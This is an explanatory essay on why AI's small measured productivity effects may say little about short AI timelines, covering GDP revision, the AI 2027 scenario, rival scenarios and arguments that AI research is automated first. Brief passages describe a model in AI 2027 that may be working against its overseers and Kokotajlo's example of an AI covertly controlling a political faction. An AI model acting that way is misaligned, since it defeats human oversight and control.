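# Do small economic effects count against short AI timelines? Scenarios in which AI research is automated before GDP moves

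## What is the dispute about?

Forecasters and economists disagree about whether the economic data so far count against short timelines for artificial intelligence (AI), which are forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, or to outdo experts at nearly all cognitive work, will arrive by about 2030. They disagree because, as of late 2026, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but its measured effect on national productivity is small.

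Both facts appear in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve. They cite AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize, and the use of AI coding tools to speed up AI research. Yet they judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and they attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They see no contradiction, because they expect large and lasting productivity effects later.

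Some people infer from these facts that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's, is a long way off. If it were close, they argue, hospitals, law firms and factories would already be getting more done with it. Others don't think the facts need explaining, because some of the best-known short-timeline forecasts predict that AI will transform work at AI companies before it transforms work elsewhere. On those forecasts, AI should have little effect on the wider economy in 2026.

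### What the economic figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. "Final" means that flour does not count once at the mill and again in the bread. The US figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and in BEA's *Glossary* it equals consumer spending plus private investment plus government spending plus net exports, which are exports minus imports. (The minus sign will matter shortly.)

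GDP can grow simply because more people work, so economists who want to see the effect of a technology look at productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labor and capital together, and its growth is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official figures. Its *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the two measures with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same mile with an excavator, so Bob's labor productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so Alice and Bob have the same TFP when it is counted as an input. Carlos's two workers dig a mile and a half with an identical excavator,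 so his TFP is 50 percent higher than Bob's. TFP captures the extra output that comes from how Carlos runs the firm.

In the usual accounting, and leaving changes in workers' skills aside, growth in labor productivity (output per hour) equals growth in TFP plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour. A country can therefore raise labor productivity just by buying machines. Labor productivity and TFP also both rise when firms work their existing staff and equipment harder, even if technology hasn't advanced, so the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that removes this effect. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5% over the four quarters to early 2026, while the corrected TFP grew by 0.07%. Anyone who claims that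 productivity is or is not responding to AI therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

All of these figures are published late and then revised. BEA issues a first estimate of a quarter's GDP about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second at 60 days and a third at 90. Every fall it publishes an annual update, which it says typically adds new data for at least the previous five years, and about every five years it revises the accounts more thoroughly. Between 2000 and 2024, the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, in either direction, between the first estimate and the third (BEA 2026). The average change from the first estimate to the latest one is larger, at 1.2 points (BEA 2023). BEA still considers its early estimates reliable because revisions seldom change the overall picture. That seems fair for judging whether the country is in recession, but less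 so for detecting an AI contribution of a few tenths of a point, which could be smaller than the average revision.

These revisions also change labor productivity, since output is its numerator. According to BLS's *Questions and Answers*, a preliminary quarterly figure comes out within 40 days and a revised one about 30 days after that. Official TFP comes out only once a year. BLS also doesn't measure AI's contribution separately, so any gain from AI is mixed into the totals with everything else that changed in the same period. In early 2026 Alex Imas thought that the gains visible in studies of individual workers had not yet reached the national figures. A big upward revision in March changed his mind, and he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the national data now showed signs of them.

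### Building AI and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies' spending on data centers counts as investment, which is part of GDP. People who use AI may also produce more in the same hours, and this higher productivity raises GDP. The economist Jason Furman describes these as the demand side and the supply side of the AI boom.

The first, data center spending, is easy to see but smaller than it looks. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Most of the equipment is imported, however. When an American company pays $100 for foreign-made servers, investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $100, and GDP doesn't change. Imports accounted for about one percentage point of the 1.3. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, Furman found that the buildout raised GDP by about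 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it, since people spend more when their shares rise. An effect of 0.3% that builds up over two years is too small to detect in growth rates that BEA revises by half a point or more.

None of this includes the gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of the simulation. Spending on data centers reflects what investors expect from AI, and it would add to GDP for a while even if the finished buildings stood idle. Gains from use are evidence of what AI already does for the people who have it. Critics of short timelines who point to small economic effects mean the effects of using AI, which this report calls "the productivity effect of AI" from here on.

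In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a guide to the public data, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the order that economists associate with general-purpose technologies. Abilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that. The diffusion lag is the time between when a technology can do a job and when it is used widely enough to show in national statistics. Both sides can accept that this lag exists. They disagree about whether AI could automate AI research before the lag ends.

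### The scenario and its vocabulary

The best-known forecast in which that happens is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published on 3 April 2025 through Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had held up unusually well, and Lifland has a leading record in RAND's forecasting contests. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that plenty of people had warned of what AI might do, but hardly anyone had worked through a plausible course of events to the end. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one, which leads its rivals by three to nine months. AI speeds up OpenBrain's research through 2026 and takes it over in 2027, and the effects reach the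 physical economy from 2028. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, and Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

The scenario keeps track of research with a number that has no counterpart in the national accounts, the AI R&D progress multiplier. It is the number of times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1.5, the scenario's figure for OpenBrain in early 2026, means that one week of work with AI yields what would otherwise have taken a week and a half. Three details of the definition are easy to miss:

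- It covers algorithms only, meaning better methods for turning computing power into ability. The authors put these at about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, then, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up AI progress as a whole by only about a quarter.
- It includes the time that experiments take to run. That separates it from uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to a group of workers such as programmers. In the scenario's March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, and the multiplier is still only 4, because experiments and computing power hold things up and extra code is worth less and less.
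- It is a relative speed. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year under human research, and the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the research runs into the same diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have met years later.

Two milestones mark how much of the research AI has taken over. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI to code. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The SAR adds "research taste", skill at deciding which experiments to run and at learning from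 the results.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones more precisely for modeling. An AC must be able to replace all the human coders at a present-day company and keep work going as fast as it would with those coders and no AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR must also match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best, using 1% of the computing power. These requirements are lower than those in the original scenario, where the "superhuman coder" had to equal a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The multipliers in AI 2027's *Summary*, 4 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, apply to those older, harder milestones.

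The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The evidence that influenced them most was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic, and GDP played no part in the update.

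### Two views and two questions

On the research-first view, AI will automate AI research before it noticeably raises national output. The large economic effects would come later, from the systems that automated research produces.

On the economy-first view, AI will visibly raise output across many industries before or while it automates AI research. If so, small economic effects are a sign that automated research is still some way off.

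People who argue about the two views often confuse a question about evidence with a question about testing. The question about evidence is whether small productivity effects are only weak evidence against short timelines. The answer depends on how probable such small effects would be in 2026 if a short timeline were correct, and how probable if it were not. If the two probabilities are close, seeing small effects should not change anyone's estimate much. Defenders of short timelines sometimes overlook that small effects would not support their view either.

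Part of the dispute is whether anyone can test a forecast that expects nothing unusual in the economy until the decisive event. If GDP is the only measure, the test comes too late to be useful, and the forecaster can dismiss every uneventful year until then. But such a forecast can also include predictions about things other than GDP. The multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, for example, is a prediction about what happens inside an AI company, and it could turn out false even if GDP did nothing unusual.

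Small economic effects may tell us little about whether AI timelines are short, and forecasts of short timelines may be testable by other means. If GDP would move too late to test a forecast, that doesn't make flat GDP evidence against it. But a forecaster who expected flat GDP still has to say what would show the forecast to be wrong before the predicted event.

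## What does AI 2027 say about the economy, year by year?

*AI 2027* gives no figures for output or productivity growth in 2025, 2026 or 2027, and it doesn't say that GDP would stay flat. Its narrative first mentions GDP in December 2027, when AI becomes much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Before then, it makes smaller economic predictions about share prices, AI companies' revenue and jobs, some of them in footnotes. The table lists these beside the progress multiplier, with a dash where the text gives nothing.

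| When | Progress multiplier | Companies, markets and jobs | GDP or unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | — | AI companies' revenue triples; yearly data center spending doubles to $400 billion | — |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Some people automate routine parts of their jobs | — |
| Late 2026 | about 2 | Stock market up 30% in the year; turmoil for junior programmers; AI takes some jobs and creates others | — |
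| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain withholds its best model | — |
| March to May 2027 | 4 | AI takes over coding at OpenBrain; the public still lacks the best models | — |
| June 2027 | 10 | — | — |
| July 2027 | — | OpenBrain releases a cheap model; hiring of new programmers nearly stops | — |
| August 2027 | 25 | Historic stock market boom | — |
| September 2027 | 50 | — | — |
| October 2027 | — | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 | Unemployment up 1% in a year |
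| December 2027, race ending | — | A boom in new software | GDP is "ballooning" |
| 2028, race ending | — | People lose jobs; robot output reaches a million a month | GDP growth is "stratospheric" |
| 2028, slowdown ending | 200 in February | Job losses accelerate; OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion | GDP growth is "stratospheric" by October |

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using a model that may be working against them. In the race ending they keep using it, and in the slowdown ending they stop using it and rebuild.

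### Through 2026

The earliest predictions are about the AI industry. The scenario's website gives OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as $35 billion. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario (Dean, 2025), gives $45 billion for 2026 and $140 billion for 2027. Both sources have the company's revenue roughly tripling every year. To check the 2027 figure, Dean cites an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch of how long the fastest-growing companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. That time has been shrinking, so doing it in four years would be a record but would fit the trend.

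Revenue on this scale would be extraordinary for one company but small relative to the US economy. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, so $45 billion is about 0.15% of it, and $140 billion is under half a percent. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for it, but that value would have to be many times what they pay before the gain stood out in the national figures.

By late 2026 the effects have spread a little further. OpenBrain, the chipmaker Nvidia and the firms that have best worked AI assistants into their business lead the stock market's 30% gain. The only occupation AI 2027 singles out is junior software engineering, because AI can now do everything that a computer science degree teaches. But people who know how to manage teams of AIs and check their work are "making a killing". The Department of Defense starts to buy from OpenBrain, slowed by bureaucracy and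 procurement rules.

All of this happens before AI has automated anyone's research, so the scenario does predict some economic signs before the decisive event. Some of these signs are poor tests, though. The S&P 500 gained about 29% in 2019, years before ChatGPT, and the scenario doesn't quantify the "turmoil" in the market for junior programmers.

### From automated coding to lost jobs in 2027

In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The company keeps it from the public, citing the model's dangers, and also because it would rather use the model for research. Its successor, Agent-3, takes over coding in March. In May, officials who have seen an early version wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, and the authors remark that OpenBrain's secrecy leaves "some breathing room before any job loss". (Taken literally, this contradicts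 the jobs that AI took in late 2026. They probably mean job loss on a large scale.)

In July, OpenBrain's rivals release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, so everyone outside the company has been working with AI about half a year behind the best. The first half of 2027 is economically quiet partly because OpenBrain chose not to sell its best model right away. A real company that sold its best model immediately might automate research just as soon and affect the economy earlier than OpenBrain does.

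OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in response to its rivals. It is ten times cheaper than Agent-3, still better than a typical OpenBrain employee, and the scenario's first mass-market AI that can stand in for a remote worker. Investors put billions into startups, and almost every white-collar profession has several credible ones promising to disrupt it. By August the White House is offering job training and unemployment insurance to a hostile public, and pointing to the stock market.

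The most informative economic prediction in AI 2027 is in a footnote to October 2027. In the scenario, AI now does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, economists remain split on its effects, and unemployment has risen by 1% over twelve months, which presumably means one percentage point. AI 2027 adds that unemployment is still well within its historic range. That is a fair description of the level, but a one-point rise in a year is large. The Sahm rule, a common recession signal, is triggered when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises just half a point above its low of the previous year.

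The footnote doesn't mention output, but it implies that output should rise. Suppose people could do roughly a third of 2024's jobs remotely. A quarter of those jobs is about 8% of all employment. If unemployment is up by only one point, most of the people who used to do that work, or would have been hired to do it, are now doing something else, and what they produce adds to what AI produces in their old jobs. Output should then be higher than it would otherwise have been, perhaps by several percent. On this reading, the scenario does automate AI research before the macroeconomic data show a large effect, but by months rather than years. The effect appears by October 2027, seven months after AI took over coding at OpenBrain and two months after it surpassed human AI researchers.

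AI 2027 also assumes very fast adoption. Agent-3-mini goes on sale in July, and by October AI is doing a quarter of remote work. Earlier models may have done some of that work, but an adoption lag of about three months would still be far shorter than economists are used to.

### GDP and the robot economy

In the race ending, output surges almost as soon as the AI is superhuman. By December 2027, government, business and the military can use software designed by OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5. AI 2027 compares the result to the dot-com boom compressed into a month. The public gets access to Agent-5 itself in 2028. People lose their jobs, but AI advisers manage the transition so well that workers are happy to be replaced, and tax revenue grows as fast as GDP.

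In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its suspect model, which could speed up research by a factor of 70, and replaces it with a more transparent one that speeds it up by a factor of 20. Congress sends displaced workers payments like those made during the COVID pandemic. By February 2028 the factor has reached 200 and job losses are accelerating, but AI 2027 doesn't mention GDP growth until October, ten months later than in the race ending. It again calls the growth "stratospheric" without giving a number.

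In AI 2027, the physical economy changes through factories in special economic zones, where the United States and China waive the usual regulations. AI directs human workers there through phones and augmented-reality glasses. AI 2027 bases its robot estimate on US car production, which is about a million a month. Converting a tenth of the car factories might then yield 100,000 robots a month. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, so the zones would double their output in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and in less time because they can buy from everyone else.

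AI 2027 comes closest to a growth forecast in an appendix. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, and in the scenario growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 32, over a few years. That would shorten the doubling time to between seven and eight months, and the economy would roughly triple in a year.

### How much of the quiet is an inference?

The claim that *AI 2027* predicts little macroeconomic signal before AI automates research is partly an inference from its silence about output. The inference is reasonable. *AI 2027* forecasts the stock market and the size of an anti-AI protest, so it would probably have mentioned a surge in GDP if it predicted one. And economists could hardly still be split in October 2027 if a productivity boom had been under way for a year. But the scenario may leave out GDP simply because it is about AI companies and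 governments. Productivity growth of 4% in 2026 would not contradict anything in it.

The lack of early economic change also depends on how fast the AIs improve. Over the course of 2027, they go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything. AI 2027 described that pace as roughly a median guess, and said it was plausible that the same progress could take up to five times as long. Five years would give businesses much more time to put the intermediate models to work, so GDP might rise well before superintelligence arrived, even if AI research were still the first thing to speed up.

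### What the skeptics and the forecasters both expect

The group stated its economic expectations more plainly in November 2025, in an essay with two of its best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as the scenario, had argued that AI would bring gradual growth, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, then wrote the first draft of the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor signed on to and Asterisk published.

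Their first point of agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By that they mean AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, so that it can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, both sides expect the following:

- Industries hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the AI and build the systems and routines to use it.
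- People whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks.
- When AI automates one part of AI research, another part holds up the rest, so research speeds up, but not dramatically.

They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet. They give no figures for GDP or productivity, but both sides predict gradual diffusion in the years before strong AGI, so slow adoption in 2026 doesn't favor either side. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit its pace, while the other three expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.

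The agreement is a little looser than its headline suggests. In the scenario, the multiplier is already 10 in June 2027, when the best human researchers are still adding something that AI can't. That seems like a dramatic speed-up. A footnote in the Asterisk essay addresses this with the forecasters' "more nuanced view" that AI gradually stops being normal as strong AGI gets closer. They think this is especially likely if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at many jobs to matching them at nearly all. So even they would expect some abnormal economic effects before strong AGI if progress is slow enough.

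The essay's dates have held up less well. All five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. The forecasters agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction about science, and the AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Neither change affects the first point, which is about what happens before strong AGI, not how long that period lasts.

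### Two other scenarios for the late 2020s

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described a similar pattern in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He gave a more specific reason to expect little economic effect beforehand. Chatbots and early agents take a lot of work to fit into a business, because someone has to build tools and redesign routines around what they can't do. A "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a company as a new hire would, needs much less of this work. Aschenbrenner thought it might well arrive before firms had finished integrating the weaker models. Firms would then never get much of the value of those models, and the economic gain from AI would come in something of a jump. He also thought that automating AI research would be enough to set off an explosion in AI's abilities, even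 if other work hadn't all been automated.

On Aschenbrenner's account, we should expect modest productivity figures a year before the jump. AI 2027 describes a similar jump when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, but partly because OpenBrain had held back better models for half a year. Aschenbrenner's jump would happen even if companies released everything they had.

In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the economy moves first. James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it as an imagined memo to investors from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it gripped Wall Street for a week in February 2026. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal.

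In the memo, companies begin to lay off white-collar workers in early 2026. Profits rise, and output per hour grows at rates not seen since the 1950s. By October 2026 job openings are below 5.5 million, down 15% on the year. Laid-off professionals spend less or take worse-paid work. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Firms that sell to these professionals lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is at 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak.

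In the memo, the AI boom continues even as demand falls, because firms pay for AI out of the wages they save. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million. Because less money reaches workers, some output appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy as wages and consumer spending. The memo calls this "Ghost GDP", its best-known phrase, which Brady (2026) picked up in a newsletter for chief executives.

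The AI in Citrini Research's memo is no stronger than OpenBrain's. In mid-2028 it writes nearly all code and handles research tasks that last many weeks, but people still coordinate the work, and nobody's research is going fifty times faster. The two scenarios differ in how quickly firms act on what AI can do and in whether people who lose office jobs find comparable ones. GDP alone would be a confusing way to tell them apart, since in the memo it rises and then falls because AI works so well. Output per hour is a better measure for 2026 because it booms that year in the memo, so ordinary productivity growth would count heavily against the memo's scenario but would not contradict *AI 2027*.

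## Why might AI research be automated before GDP moves?

In *AI 2027*, one company hands its research over to AI before most other employers have begun to reorganize around AI. Kokotajlo had argued more than four years earlier that events could happen in roughly this order, and his argument doesn't depend on any particular date.

### GDP growth as a delayed effect

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, December 2020) objects to an inference Kokotajlo sometimes heard, that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise AI would already be adding a little to world growth.

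His reply was that growth is a late effect of AI's abilities. AI raises output only after someone has built a system that can raise it and enough people have put that system to work. He compared forecasting AI from GDP to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. The same advances in AI will have other effects, and some of those may come before GDP moves, in which case forecasters won't be able to use GDP to see them coming.

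Kokotajlo was concerned with the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some of his examples don't involve automated research. For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a single copy might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. Someone could therefore accept his argument while doubting that AI will automate AI research soon.

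Kokotajlo's example closest to *AI 2027* is a "sonic boom" in research tools. (An aircraft flying faster than sound passes overhead before anyone on the ground hears it.) In this example, a new AI tool could lift world growth above its usual 3% a year, but needs several years to spread. The researchers who already have it use it to build a better tool, then use that to build an even better one. One of these successors brings about the point of no return while the original is still spreading. In a future Kokotajlo sketched along these lines, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% "without stopping at 30%". People in that future notice AI beforehand because weaker systems are already very profitable and research is visibly accelerating, but they don't see it in GDP.

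He also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. Yet world GDP was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't really take off until about 1850, so anyone relying on world GDP to detect European dominance would have noticed it a century or more too late.

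This example shows that power can shift before output does, but relying on it heavily would be a mistake, as Kokotajlo said. It gives little support to the idea of a research loop, because sailing ships did not design better sailing ships. World totals can also hide unusual growth in the leading countries, where an economist would look first today.

Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could easily come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it, and claimed only that GDP is "tenuously and noisily connected" to what matters. He also answered the objection that some extra growth should come first because AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can be dangerous. He replied that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, before growth accelerated, and that the tasks needed for a point of no return could easily be among them. The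 objection applies just as well to AI research, so for the research-first view it matters whether AI research is among the first tasks to be automated.

### Why AI research could be among the first tasks to go

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the results. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide it into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expect AI to take over the second part sooner, because there is plenty of existing code to learn from and code is easier to evaluate. Developers improve models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which is easier when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check in minutes whether new code runs twice as fast as the old code, much sooner than anyone could check whether a merger was wise.

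Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes what models can do when someone has defined success in advance. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the size of these numbers depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

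Choosing which problems to work on may be the most important part of AI research. Anthropic answers that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI can do most of the work before it has good judgment about what to work on. But so far, people still direct the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced. Of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed someone to step in at least once.

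AI companies also train their models to be good at research in particular. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's 2025 model is better at AI research than at anything else, because the company prioritized those skills and had a large store of its own code to train on. Later, OpenBrain trains a model by giving it a few hundred chips and a research problem to solve with a thousand copies of itself. Real companies have a similar incentive to put AI research ahead of work like loan approvals, which no AI company needs to automate to survive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, as the core of the business plan in the company's share prospectus. According to the prospectus, Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

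The companies are also their own first customers. Their researchers don't have to buy the model, wait for procurement or ask an outside supplier to connect it to their software. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), described this as three days of research output, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. It still shows strikingly high adoption. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the code that staff merged rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months.

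Adoption is uneven even in these companies. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in August, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Kahn took the gap to mean that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. So AI companies also have a diffusion lag, but it seems to last only months.

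### Keeping the best models in-house

OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly to use it for research, and a real company might do the same. Selling such a model would help rivals, and the chips used to serve customers couldn't be used for experiments. For these reasons, Dean expected the leading company to cut the share of its computing power that serves customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, and to raise the share for research experiments from 4% to 35%.

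Under these conditions, GDP would reflect only the AI that companies sell, so economists could measure the effects of every public model perfectly and still underestimate how far AI research had advanced.

Companies withholding their newest models could explain several months of little economic change just before AI automates research, but it is a poor explanation for several years of it. In Dean's projection, the leading company's total computing power grows so much that the part serving customers rises from the equivalent of 75,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024) to about 2 million. Customers lack only the newest models, and can keep getting more out of the older ones. Companies also need revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would be hard to pay for without selling very good models.

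### Two bottlenecks

Whether the economy changes soon after a company automates its research depends on two kinds of bottleneck that *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) distinguishes. Some limit AI itself, above all the supply of computing power. Others, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories, limit automation.

With both kinds in place, AI improves slowly, alongside the economy. Slightly better AI automates a little more work, including some of the work in chip factories. The extra chips make AI slightly better again, and the cycle takes decades. GDP would then be a reasonable guide to AI's progress, because the wider economy would have to grow before AI could improve much more.

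Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the bottlenecks on automation but think AI can largely get around the ones on AI progress by making better use of the chips it already has. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. AI could then go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year without waiting for new factories or new laws. Alexander describes the result as a data center full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Superintelligence would start on an economy organized much as it was the year before, whereas in the gradual case, AI that is 30% smarter automates a world that AI 25% smarter has already reshaped.

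That economy would still take time to change. Firms would have to decide which decisions to trust to AI and who answers for its mistakes. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, argues that regulation might keep AI from changing housing or medicine much, so very capable AI might not make everyone rich, but that the same rules would be unlikely to keep it out of AI safety research. They would also do little to stop AI research in general. A builder needs permits and a drug company needs clinical trials, but a company testing a new training method mostly needs chips. Anthropic similarly says that even full self-improvement would not immediately change industrial production or markets, because greater intelligence can't reveal sooner what a drug does over decades of use.

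Factories and equipment also take time to build, so the physical economy would change after AI research is automated, even in a very fast transition. Alexander's example of such a transition is Willow Run, the factory Ford built for the US government during the Second World War. It had almost unlimited money and political support, and was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. *AI 2027* has superintelligence manage a comparable transition in about one year, which Alexander admits he doubts.

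### Does computing power limit research?

The most serious objection is that AI can't get around the first bottleneck, the supply of chips. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. If a company added a million brilliant AI researchers but no chips, the main effect might be more experiments waiting to run.

How much this matters depends on whether extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas to estimate how much more researchers would produce with faster coding. If coding takes up a share β of their time and AI multiplies the amount of code by M, their output is multiplied by M^β. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer. If coding takes up half of researchers' time, the formula implies that an increase of that size multiplies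 their output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that plentiful code can partly substitute for everything else, while Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, assumes that it can't. Under Amdahl's law, if half the work becomes 8 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole job takes 9/16 as long, a speed-up of about 1.8. The speed-up can never exceed 2, however fast the coding gets. If coding became 100 times faster, Cobb-Douglas would give a speed-up of 10, but Amdahl's law would still give just under 2.

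Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate falls between these. They think AI that could do all the coding, about 100 times faster than people do now, would make research as a whole about 5 times faster. They based this on how a company could use nearly free coding to get more out of the same chips.

| What the company could do with nearly free coding | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Give most of its chips to the best project, since the next experiment is always ready | 1.5x to 3x |
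| Run smaller experiments, and choose research that needs fewer chips | 1.2x to 2x |
| Catch bugs before a run, and stop a run once the result is clear | 1.2x to 2x |
| Test more things in each experiment | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Lose some variety, because copies of one AI share blind spots | 0.8x to 1x |

These combine to about 5.8x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5x. Each item is plausible, but all of the numbers are guesses. When they applied the same method to an AI that also chooses the experiments, they got a speed-up of 417x, which they set aside because it seemed too high. As they acknowledge, that result is a reason to distrust the method in the coding case as well.

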